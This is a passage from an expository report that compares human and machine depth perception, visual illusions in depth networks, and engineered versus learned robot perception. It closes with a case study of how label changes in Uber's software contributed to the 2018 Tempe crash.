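where σ_D² is the variance of the distances the observer expects, σ_S² the variance of the expected sizes and σ_h² the variance of the error in measuring the image. Suppose the measurement error is negligible. If distances and sizes vary equally, the weight is 0.5, and halving the image multiplies the estimated distance by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, instead of 2. If the variance of the sizes falls to a quarter, the weight rises to 0.8 and the factor to 1.7. The formula has the same form as the one Noor and Arifin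 use to explain why networks' estimates of focal length respond too weakly to zoom.

Experiments confirm that people rely more on image size to judge distance when objects vary less in size. In *Judging an unfamiliar object's distance from its retinal image size* (Sousa, Brenner and Smeets, 2011), people indicated the distance of virtual cubes in complete darkness. Most judged smaller cubes to be farther away, and they relied on image size twice as strongly in sessions where the cubes varied little in size. The cubes they had just seen affected what size they treated as likely. But in *The effect of variability in other objects' sizes* (Sousa, Smeets and Brenner, 2012), the variety of sizes among surrounding or dissimilar objects made almost no difference to how much people relied on image size.

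There is therefore no single human weighting for a network to copy. People adjust their weighting within a session, whereas a typical depth network keeps the values it had at the end of training. People also weight cues imperfectly. Battaglia and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people tried to intercept a moving ball, sometimes after touching it. Touching the ball helped them judge its distance, but every participant except one gave touch less weight than its reliability justified.

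People can also give size too much weight. Suppose a ball 0.3 m wide is 10 m away, a ball 2 m wide is 20 m away, and both approach at 5 m/s. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, their images are 30 and 100 pixels wide. The small ball will arrive in 2 seconds and the large one in 4, as their rates of growth indicate. People shown simulated approaches of this kind typically answer that the larger object will arrive first. Psychologists call this the size-arrival effect.

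### Matching human judgments

A network can match human judgments of collisions without being trained on them. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) used data from 178 people who had watched one shape move towards another. The stationary shape disappeared, and each person pressed a key when they expected the collision. When the true collision time was the same, people pressed 31 milliseconds earlier on average if a notched side faced the moving shape, as if they had partly filled in the notch.

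Gizdov and colleagues compared these responses with collision times computed from the output of segmentation networks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. A program moved the marked shapes at their true speeds until they overlapped. Early in training, the networks filled in the notches too much, so the effect was larger than in people. Late in training, they traced the notches more precisely, and the effect was smaller than in people. All 16 networks matched the human value partway through training, after which their outlines became more accurate but their collision times became less human-like.

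A simple geometric procedure matched people about as well as the networks did. It closed narrow gaps in the correct outline, using one parameter fitted to the human data, and came within 1.6 milliseconds of the human effect. The networks came within 0.8 to 14.5 milliseconds at their best. A close match is therefore weak evidence of how people or networks arrive at the answer. In people, the effect also grew from 21 to 53 milliseconds as the time to collision increased, but the networks processed only one still frame and could not reproduce this increase.

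*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, by Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, compares people with VGGT, a network that learned to predict depth and camera positions from several views of a scene. Each trial shows three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints, and the task is to pick the image of a different object. VGGT matched human accuracy, while large networks trained on single images did much worse. VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people got wrong, and people took longer on trials where the right answer emerged only in the network's later layers. Agreement on accuracy, errors and response times is harder to explain as coincidence than agreement on average accuracy alone.

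### Errors on ordinary photographs

To compare mistakes in judging distance, Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, asked people how many metres away marked points were in 654 photographs of rooms. After excluding unreliable participants, they had answers from 742 people. A curve fitted to the averages was

judged distance = 2.37 × (true distance)^0.543 − 0.808

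The fit to people's distance estimates gives 2.6 m for a point 2 m away and 6.5 m for a point 8 m away, so people overestimated short distances and underestimated long ones. They also judged points lower in the picture to be nearer. For points at the same true distance, the fitted estimate was about 4 m shorter at the bottom of the picture than at the top.

Most of the 31 networks that estimate distance directly in metres also compressed long distances, but less than people did. The networks were less biased by height in the picture, and some trained on KITTI driving scenes had the opposite bias.

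Kubota and Fukiage measured the overall resemblance between two sets of judgments with a partial correlation, which removes what the true distances explain. The correlation was 0.81 between two groups of people and mostly 0.15 to 0.2 between people and networks, with a maximum of about 0.4. Squaring these numbers shows that the two groups of people shared about 65% of the remaining variation, while a typical network shared at most 4% with people. The networks resembled one another (0.42 on average) more than they resembled people (0.19).

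Kubota and Fukiage then collected new judgments for both rooms and KITTI driving scenes and compared them with 69 networks in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025). The networks whose errors most resembled people's had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate networks resembled one another but not people. A network's resemblance to people indoors weakly predicted its resemblance outdoors, with a correlation of 0.28. Kubota and Fukiage caution that even a network with human-like errors may rely on different cues than people do.

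### Flat pictures that appear to have depth

Artists and advertisers design some pictures to look three-dimensional to people, which makes them a natural test of whether machines make the same mistakes as people. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. For 72 real scenes, they photographed paintings, pictures and screens with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side, and measured the true distances with a laser depth camera.

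Networks that use a single image did badly on these scenes. Depth Pro's estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 65.9% of pixels, compared with 99.2% for RAFT-Stereo, a network that matches points between two images. Much of this gap came from errors of scale, since Depth Pro's score rose to 93.8% when Yao and colleagues used the true distances to correct its scale and offset. A smaller gap in shape remained. When they converted the corrected depths to shifts between the two images, the shifts were wrong by more than 5 pixels at 24.7% of pixels, compared with 3.0% for RAFT-Stereo.

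VGGT matched people closely at recognising shapes and can compare views, but it was wrong by more than 5 pixels at 37.2% of pixels. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. A network that performs like people on one task therefore may not use a second view to recognise that a picture is flat.

Stereo matching fails on glass and mirrors. On another set of images, RAFT-Stereo was wrong by more than 2 pixels at 67.8% of pixels on transparent surfaces and 13.1% elsewhere. Yao and colleagues reduced the figure for transparent surfaces to 56.8% with a system in which a vision-language model helps choose between the stereo and single-image estimates in each part of the scene.

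The surroundings of a picture also affect depth estimates. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements on flat or gently curved surfaces. They tested networks on each full photograph and on crops that removed much of the surroundings. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly estimated that a painted stretch of road was flat when given the full photograph, but its depth map showed obstacles there when only that stretch was visible.

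Nguyen and colleagues scored how sharply each depth map bent within the painted area, because they had no measured distances. Every network they tested produced false structure. In a control test, the score was 861 with the illusion and 54 after they edited it out. Further training cut Depth Anything V2's score on the main test by 94%. The researchers did not test whether the retrained network still detected potholes, kerbs and speed bumps, where a flatter estimate would be dangerous.

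Both tests compare the networks' output with the physical surface, not with people's judgments of the same pictures. People would probably see depth too, since the artists intended it, but not necessarily in the same places or by the same amount.

Models can also give the human response to an illusion when no illusion is present. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, showed vision-language models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none. The models often described an illusion anyway, a mistake that an ordinary look at the picture should prevent.

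### A tunnel painted on a wall

Suppose an artist paints a realistic tunnel on a wall 20 m ahead of a robot, so that the tunnel's far end appears to be 60 m away. The table shows the most likely estimate of the distance to that far end.

| Observer | Likely estimate |
|---|---|
| A person looking at a photograph taken from the robot's position | A tunnel, ending far beyond 20 m |
| A person walking towards the wall with both eyes open | A wall at about 20 m |
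| A single-image network | About 60 m, if its scale is right |
| A stereo camera with software that matches points | 20 m |
| A laser scanner | 20 m |

A person walking toward a wall painted to look like a tunnel has cues that a photograph lacks. If the wall is 20 m away and the far end of a real tunnel would be 60 m away, walking 10 m would make the image of the real far end 1.2 times as large, but it doubles the image of the painted one. The person's two eyes also receive slightly different views. These cues are weaker from a distance or at speed, so a person might be deceived for longer.

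A single-image network has neither cue, even on video, if it treats each frame separately. It might still give the right answer if the frame includes the edges of the wall, as with the painted road. The engineered formula for time to contact also needs only one camera, but it uses movement. At 10 m/s, the painting grows in the image at the rate of a surface 2 seconds away, so the formula gives the correct time to the wall without distinguishing a painting from a tunnel.

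A point shifts between a stereo camera's two images by the focal length times the distance between the lenses, divided by the distance to the point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, everything on a wall 20 m away shifts by 6 pixels, even if the wall is painted to look like a tunnel. The far end of a real tunnel, 60 m away, would shift by only 2 pixels. The painting makes the shift easier to measure, because its details are easier to match between the images than a blank wall. But a network like VGGT could receive both images and still give too much weight to the painted perspective.

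A laser scanner's pulse takes 133 nanoseconds to reach the wall and return, but would take 400 if it had to travel to the far end of a real tunnel and back. The paint may change the strength of the reflection but hardly affects its timing. If the artist had hung a large mirror instead, the mirror could deflect the pulse onto another object, and the scanner would overestimate the distance to the wall.

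### Illusions as out-of-distribution errors

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, argues that human vision fails on illusions for the same reason that networks fail on unfamiliar data. The visual system learns from the real world and makes assumptions that usually hold there, but illusions violate them. The painted tunnel fits this account well, because flat surfaces with the perspective of a deep space are rare outside human art. A commenter cites an illusion in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. The effect varies between cultures, possibly because some people grow up around fewer straight lines.

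However, people also make large, consistent errors on ordinary photographs of rooms. Photographs are unusual in that they lack the depth cues of a real room, but people also underestimate long distances in real scenes. Like networks, people can make errors even when the input is not unusual. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes the argument that any intelligent system has to go beyond the information it receives and therefore risks being wrong.

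The account is also hard to test. Engineers can compare a new image with a network's training set, but nobody has a record of everything a person has seen. Without that record, researchers might call an image out-of-distribution just because it causes an illusion, which would make the explanation circular. Illusions also don't all seem to have the same cause. EBSCO's *Optical illusions* describes a single theory of illusions as unlikely, partly because some have counterparts in touch.

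Another commenter on the post objects that adversarial images, altered slightly to make a network fail, can cause almost any wrong label, while human illusions cause a small set of understandable errors. The reply is that adversarial images usually work on only one model and stop working when they are transformed, whereas people can move around and look again. This answers part of the objection, but it also implies that people and networks encounter their failures under different conditions.

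### Predicting a network's errors by imagining its view

If a network perceives as people do, then people should be able to predict its errors by imagining themselves in its place. This assumes that the network uses the same cues as people, that it weighs them the same way, and that people know how their own vision would respond.

The evidence that networks and people share cues is mixed. Many networks contain information about human cues, but some also use cues that few people would think of. One of Noor and Arifin's retrained models used blur to detect zoom. MonoDepth relied on dark edges under objects, so a fridge on the road could disappear from its depth map for lack of a shadow.

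Shared weighting has less support. The typical network shares at most 4% of the variation in people's errors on photographs of rooms. Its resemblance to people also changes between indoor and outdoor scenes, so a network that matched people in one building might not match them on the road outside. The most accurate networks are not the most human-like, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that a network resembles people.

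People also have limited insight into their own vision. They have access to the result of visual processing but not to its steps, as the LessWrong post points out. Few would guess that they fill in notches when judging a collision, or that they judge points low in a photograph to be metres nearer. Knowing about an illusion doesn't usually make it go away, so what a person knows can differ from what they perceive.

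The argument doesn't require that insight if people look at the robot's actual camera image instead of imagining the scene, because they can judge the image by eye without knowing how their vision works. For example, someone who imagines standing in front of the painted tunnel will probably expect the robot to recognise a painting, because a person there could move and use both eyes. If they look at a single frame from the robot's camera instead, they may see a tunnel and correctly predict the error.

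A person looking at the frame would not have spotted the fridge error, because they would see a fridge there with or without a shadow. They would also wrongly predict that a stereo camera or a laser scanner would miss the wall, when both would detect it. Researchers could test the argument directly by showing people a robot's camera images, asking them to mark where its distance estimates will be wrong, and comparing those marks with the robot's measured errors.

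## Engineered and learned systems tested on the same tasks

The formulas, landers and depth networks described so far did different jobs, so comparing their errors can't show which kind of perception copes better with a given change. A fair comparison would test both kinds on the same robot and task, under the same change in conditions. It would also specify which parts of each system are learned, because many robots that researchers call classical now contain neural networks. Even the closest studies fall short of this standard in some way.

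### Searching unfamiliar homes for a couch

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested three systems on one wheeled robot in six homes. The robot had a camera that measures both colour and depth. It began each trip without a map and had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed by repeatedly moving forward 25 cm or turning 30 degrees. A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of the right kind of object, after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each system attempted the same 60 trips:

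- The classical system drew a map of the home as seen from above and marked obstacles and objects on it. It kept driving to the nearest unexplored area until the object it needed appeared on the map.
- The modular system used the same map and path planner, but a trained network chose where to explore, based on what was already on the map.
- The end-to-end system used a network to turn images, depth and the robot's position directly into movements. The network had learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulated homes.

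| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The last row overstates the end-to-end system's decline because its two figures come from different networks. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions of the system and tested each on a simulation benchmark and on ten trips in a real home.

| Version | Camera in training | Object-outlining network trained on | Learning method | Simulation benchmark | Real home |
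|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The benchmark's | Simulated images | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | The robot's | Simulated images | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | The robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations, then trial and error | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | The robot's | Real photographs | Demonstrations only | 48% | 30% |

The version that scored 77% in simulation failed on all ten real trips. Gervet and colleagues used version 4 for the 60 trips, which gave the end-to-end approach its best chance. Its success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the real home, a loss of about half. Comparing that 23% with the other version's 77% would overstate the loss as 70%. Each change that improved the simulation score left the real score the same or made it worse, so a developer with only the simulator would have chosen one of the two networks that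 never succeeded in the real home.

The "classical" system was partly learned, because it marked objects on the map using Mask R-CNN, a network trained on photographs to outline objects. The modular system used the same network, so the two differed only in how they chose where to explore. Of the classical system's 12 failures, three came from Mask R-CNN's mistakes, six from the depth camera and three from poor exploration.

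The modular system's lead of six trips over the classical system is weak evidence that learned exploration is better. The two systems had different outcomes on only ten trips, with the modular system succeeding on eight and the classical system on two. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The end-to-end system succeeded on only 14 of the 60 trips, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

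### Why maps transferred and images did not

Gervet and colleagues attribute the gap to each network's input. The modular system's exploration network received a map divided into 5 cm squares, each marked as containing an obstacle, a couch and so on. A simulated couch and a real couch look different in an image but similar on the map. The end-to-end network received the images themselves, which differ in texture and lighting between simulation and the real world.

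Gervet and colleagues tested object-outlining networks on real and simulated images. A network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end network interprets a new image at every step, so its errors can accumulate over a trip.

The map also made it easy to change cameras. The horizontal field of view was 79 degrees for the simulated camera and 42 degrees for the robot's, so a couch at the same distance fills about 2.1 times as much of the image's width on the robot. The mapping software converts pixels into positions with a formula, so an engineer only has to enter the new camera's values. Gervet and colleagues had to retrain the end-to-end network for the new camera.

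However, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a map from the benefit of real training images. In both map-based systems, the only network that processed images had learned from real photographs. Version 4 of the end-to-end system received outlines from the same network, but it also processed raw images with layers trained only in simulation. Testing an end-to-end network that received the outlines without the raw images would have helped to separate the two benefits, but Gervet and colleagues note that they did not run this test.

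Five of the modular system's six remaining failures came from the depth camera, an untrained component. When the robot approached a doorway at an angle, noise in the depth readings could make the doorway look closed, which cut off the room behind it. Reflections from a TV screen could give distances beyond the sensor's range, so the TV never appeared on the map. A mirror could add a second bed to the map where there was really a wall, because the mapping formula assumes that light travels straight from an object to the camera.

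The simulator predicted the modular system's success rate in real homes fairly well, but not the causes of its failures. In simulation, more than half of the failures came from misidentified objects, which caused none of the failures in the real homes. The simulator also assumed perfect depth readings, so it could not have predicted failures caused by depth errors.

### A planner compared with a vision-language-action model

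Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for robot arms, with newer networks in both systems. Their system, TiPToP, takes one pair of images with a stereo camera. Ready-made networks estimate depth, outline the objects, suggest grasps and translate the instruction into a goal, such as "the crackers are on the tray". An engineered planner then searches for a sequence of movements that reaches the goal without collisions. They compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a VLA trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot. Both received the same instructions and starting scenes.

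| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Moving one object among others | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Interpreting the instruction, e.g. "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's developers recorded 28 successes for TiPToP and 9 for the VLA in 40 trials each. An outside team using its own robot recorded 42 successes for TiPToP and 27 for the VLA in 75 trials each, a smaller advantage for TiPToP. The remaining trials were in simulation.

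The VLA did better where TiPToP's design assumptions failed. To plan quickly, TiPToP represents each object by its convex hull, the shape of a skin stretched tightly around it. This works for a can but fills in the hollow side of a banana. When the task was to put a banana in a bin, TiPToP failed all ten times and the VLA succeeded nine times. TiPToP also observes the scene only once and assumes that nothing unexpected happens afterward. If a cube slips out of the gripper, TiPToP continues with the original plan, while the VLA can try again. When the task was to put red cubes on a plate, TiPToP succeeded in one of five trials and the VLA in all five.

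Because TiPToP has separate parts, its developers could trace each failure to one of them. In another 173 trials, they attributed 31 of 55 failures to bad grasps, 13 to wrong object shapes, 6 to the network that identifies objects and 5 to the planner. They consider this difficult to do for an end-to-end network.

We can learn little about engineered perception from this comparison, because TiPToP's perception is almost entirely learned. The two systems also used different cameras, and TiPToP observed the scene once while the VLA observed it continuously. As with the home robots, the main engineered part is an explicit description of the scene between perception and movement.

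### A drone that learned distance from its own oscillations

Engineers can also add learned perception to a formula whose weaknesses they already know. *Enhancing optical-flow-based control by learning visual appearance cues for flying robots* (De Croon, De Wagter and Seidl, 2021) does this for a small drone that navigates by optical flow. As in the earlier calculations for landing at constant divergence, such a drone begins to oscillate near the ground because optical flow does not give its height, which it needs to set a suitable gain.

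Optical flow also provides little information about obstacles straight ahead, because points move more slowly the nearer they are to the centre of the image. If two branches are both 2 seconds away, one that is 200 pixels from the centre moves at 100 pixels a second, while one that is 4 pixels from the centre, which the drone is about to hit, moves at only 2 pixels a second.

Both problems would disappear if the drone could judge distance from how things look. To learn this, it needed images labelled with distances, which optical flow could not provide. De Croon and colleagues got the labels using de Croon's earlier method, which infers distance from the gain at which the drone begins to oscillate. The network learned to predict this gain from the image, and the controller can use the prediction without converting it to metres.

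Robohub's *Self-supervised learning of visual appearance solves fundamental problems of optical flow* (2021), by the same three researchers, describes how this worked for obstacles. The drone flew forward and kept its height steady by holding the vertical optical flow at zero. As it neared an obstacle, it began to oscillate, and the growing oscillation provided labels for the images it was taking. This way, a drone can learn how fine grass looks from different heights, or how thick tree trunks appear at different distances.

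After training, the drone landed smoothly and faster than before. It also avoided obstacles more often at higher speeds. Because learning was added to an existing robot, this is a fairly clean comparison of control with and without learned distance estimates. The *optical_flow_landing* documentation for Paparazzi UAV, an open-source autopilot, describes an engineered alternative that continuously measures distance by adjusting the gain. Its drawback is that the drone oscillates all the way to the ground.

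Learning alone doesn't overcome the limits of optical flow. *Seeing Through Pixel Motion* (2024) trained a drone to avoid obstacles using optical flow from one camera. The drone was agile in natural environments but performed worse than drones that navigate by depth, partly because optical flow is ambiguous near the direction of travel. De Croon and colleagues' drone, by contrast, improved because it also used the appearance of objects.

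That cue also works only if surfaces look as they did during training. The earlier formula, in which a landing becomes unstable when the gain exceeds twice the height divided by the time step, can be used to estimate the effect of an unfamiliar surface. Suppose the drone has learned over grass to set its gain to half this limit. Artificial turf with a texture half as coarse looks like grass from twice the height, so the drone would double its usual gain, reaching the limit and the verge of oscillation at any height. Over a surface twice as coarse as grass, it would halve its usual gain and respond sluggishly.

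These are calculations from a simplified model, not test results. They suggest that overestimating the height would be easier to detect than underestimating it, because it would cause obvious oscillation. The drone could in principle also learn the new surface by using the new oscillations as labels, a built-in source of corrections that most learned systems lack.

### A different object in the usual place

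Newer robot policies have learned from far more data than this drone, but they can depend on equally narrow conditions. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested three VLAs and three world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change, in about 196,000 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks. In one set of tests, the researchers added an object that could be mistaken for the target. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

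| Model | Normal scene | Extra object of the same colour | Extra object in the target's usual place | Extra object in the arm's usual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 92.8% | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.0% | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 94.5% | 4.8% | 38.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 91.5% | 8.0% | 47.5% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 94.0% | 14.5% | 34.8% |

An object of the same colour as the target had little effect, but an object in the target's usual place sharply reduced the success rate and made the gripper touch only the wrong object much more often. Tests on a real arm gave the same result. π0.5 succeeded in all 20 normal trials across two tasks, but in only one of 20 after the researchers moved the target nearby and put another object in its place. LaWAM's successes fell from 16 to none.

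The models seem to have learned both what the target looks like and where it usually is, and to rely more on its location. Tests that covered the target in the camera images also suggest this. π0.5 still succeeded 93.4% of the time across different amounts and timings of covering, whereas covering the gripper and the points of contact reduced its success rate to 47.5%. Other clues, such as a glimpse of the target before it was covered, could partly explain the high success rate, but they would not explain why the gripper reached for the wrong object.

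The cause is similar to that of MonoDepth's dependence on vertical position, one of two cues that agreed in its training images. In the demonstrations for these tasks, an object's appearance and location both indicated what to pick up, so high scores on ordinary scenes couldn't show which cue the models used.

A factory arm programmed to pick up whatever is at fixed coordinates would make the same mistake, but its programmer chose the coordinates and would know that the part has to be there. A system like TiPToP, which locates the target before each task, should handle a moved target if the move happens before the system takes its images. This is a prediction, because *LIBERO-VPro* tested only learned policies.

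The models also had trouble when the scene required a different action. Placing an object in a different pose, such as a bowl upside down, reduced success to 25–30%. They did much better when the bowl was in its normal pose but the image made that pose ambiguous. Changing the target's shape also had a smaller effect, and the models still succeeded about 80–88% of the time. They therefore had more difficulty changing the plan than interpreting an unfamiliar image.

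### Programs written with exact geometry

A written program can also depend on conditions present only during its development. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had AI coding agents write and revise programs for simulated robot arms. In some runs, the program first received the exact position and shape of every object from the simulator. The agent then had to convert it to use simulated cameras and depth sensors, and could keep revising it. In other runs, the program used the cameras from the start.

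One program for a kitchen task gripped a pot by a narrow tab on the handle, with a usable area only a few millimetres wide. It succeeded 90–100% of the time with exact geometry, but with camera-based perception its success rate fell to 0–30% and later to zero. The agent repeatedly identified the tab as the problem, yet it adjusted how the arm reached for it and how often it retried instead of gripping the pot somewhere else.

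In a task of placing gears on pegs, success in one run fell from 70–90% to at most 7%. The converted program located the pegs with the front camera, where each raised peg covered only two or three pixels of the depth image. Each peg covered about 18 pixels in the overhead camera's image. A program that had used the overhead camera from the start reached 97–100% success, so that camera provided the information the converted program needed.

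Starting with exact geometry wasn't always harmful. The table shows each task's average success rate over three runs, measured at the end of development.

| Task | Exact geometry first | Cameras throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Threading a needle | 86% | 2% |
| Putting a mug in a drawer | 93% | 77% |
| Loading a coffee machine | 76% | 64% |
| Plugging in a USB-C cable | 31% | 16% |
| Placing gears | 33% | 40% |
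| Kitchen | 33% | 62% |
| Hanging tools | 16% | 63% |

An agent given exact geometry can work out the order of steps without perception errors, but it has no reason to avoid steps that require more precision than a camera can provide. A language model wrote the kitchen program's rules as code, so the program was neither hand-engineered nor a trained network. Because the code was explicit, someone could find the line that commanded the grip on the tab. Several more rounds of revision still did not fix the problem, even though its cause was known.

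### Where broader training data helps

If failures come from conditions missing in training, adding those conditions should help. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested this in a driving simulator built from recordings of real roads. They trained networks to steer on rural roads on dry summer days, then changed one or more factors in the surroundings at a time. A drive succeeded if the car completed 200 steps (just under 7 seconds) without a serious error.

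On average, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and rain reduced it by about 7%. The effects of combined changes weren't additive. Switching to urban roads and night together reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, while some combinations of a new season and night reduced it by more than 80%.

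The networks performed much better when their visual features came from a model already trained on a large and varied collection of images. A steering network trained from scratch succeeded 63%, 56% and 49% of the time after one, two and three changes. With features from BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text, it succeeded 89%, 88% and 90% of the time. However, BLIP-2 took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, in which time a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover about 35 m. DINO took about 40 milliseconds and averaged 84% across the unfamiliar conditions, compared with 88.5% for BLIP-2.

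Broad pretraining helped more with some changes than others. The BLIP-2 version succeeded 99% of the time on snowy rural roads in winter but only 61% on urban roads on a dry summer day. A snowy road looks very different from a summer one but may have the same layout, while an urban road has a different layout. Adding rural night drives to the training data raised the urban result to 70%. Adding urban drives as well raised success on a related test, urban roads with animals, from 64% with the original training data to 87.5%. Success on the original rural roads fell by only one or two percentage points.

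The content of the training data may matter more than the amount. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14 improved average success by 11.8 percentage points, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A network trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for the network trained on five spring drives.

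Changes in where a sensor is mounted also remain difficult to handle. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition that included tests of such changes for lidar, a laser scanner that measures the positions of many points. In one test, teams had to detect objects using lidar mounted in positions absent from the training data. A standard network scored 0.605 and the winner 0.784, where 1 is perfect. Both scores are for unfamiliar positions, so they measure the winner's improvement over the standard network, not how much accuracy is lost when the sensor moves.

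A formula can correct the position of each lidar point once an engineer enters the scanner's new mounting position. This correction only partly helps a network that recognises a car from its pattern of points, because a lower or higher scanner hits different parts of the car. In another test, teams adapted a detector trained on data from cars for use on a four-legged robot. For pedestrians, the standard method scored 41.5% and the overall winner 52.9%. Both could use unlabelled scans from the robot. A common approach is to have the network label these scans, then train it further on only the more reliable labels. Kong and colleagues attribute part of the leading teams' gains to better filtering of these labels.

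For robot arms, training on data from the test environment can reverse the ranking of planners and learned policies, but not on every task. On MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks that Shen and colleagues also used, the learned policy π0.5-DROID picked up the right object in 36.4% of attempts and the planner TiPToP in 68.7%. MolmoBot, a learned policy trained on data from the same family of simulators, reached 92.8%. But in tasks that required putting one object next to another, TiPToP succeeded in 38.0% of attempts and MolmoBot in 28.7%.

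Broad pretraining can also lose much of its benefit if the final training is narrow. π0.5 had learned from many kinds of data before its developers trained it on the demonstrations for the tabletop tasks in *LIBERO-VPro*. Of the five models in the table, it did best when another object took the target's usual place, but it still failed more than three quarters of the time. Demonstrations in which the target and the other objects often swap places would probably discourage a policy from relying on location, because a policy that reached for the usual place would fail during training. More demonstrations with the same layout would not help with this.

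## Road vehicles that combine learned and engineered perception

Cars with automated driving functions usually combine learned and engineered perception. Typically, a trained network labels the objects around the car, and engineered rules then track those objects, predict where they will go and decide when to brake. Like the Schiaparelli lander's software, these rules can work as specified and still contribute to a crash.

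The car's software does three jobs, and a failure can start in any of them. Perception estimates what is around the car and where. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning chooses what the car does in response.

### Changing labels in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, carried a lidar, eight radars and several cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system recorded no sensor faults during the trip.

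Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Such labels usually come from a trained network, but the failure described here could happen with any classifier whose labels change. To predict an object's path, the software combined a typical goal for that label with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

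Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The woman's label changed repeatedly:

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
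| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

After each change of label, the software had only her current position, so it could not calculate her movement. When a label lasted a little longer, the software again assumed that she was travelling along the road. It never predicted that she would cross. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 3.5 m in 2.5 seconds, which is most of the width of a lane on that road.

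The software never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Even the right label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk and could predict their path only from their observed speed.

The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left room to stop.

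The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

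Perception, prediction and planning all contributed, but the main error was in prediction. The lidar had located the woman repeatedly, and a line through those positions would have shown her moving towards the car's lane. The tracking rule relied on an object's label staying the same long enough to build up a new history of positions. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times without a crash of this kind.

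Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the crash data through the new version. The new software labelled the woman a pedestrian from about 88 m away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. It also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the new tracking rule would have helped by itself.

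### Why cruise control may ignore a stopped car

Radar measures how fast an object is approaching. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s, a lorry ahead moving at 25 m/s approaches it at 5 m/s. A stopped car approaches at 30 m/s, but so do road signs, bridges and everything else fixed to the ground. Speed therefore makes the lorry easy to pick out but does not distinguish the stopped car from a bridge. Direction doesn't help much at long range either, because a bridge 5 m above the radar and 150 m away is less than 2 degrees above the horizontal, and many car radars measure vertical angles poorly.

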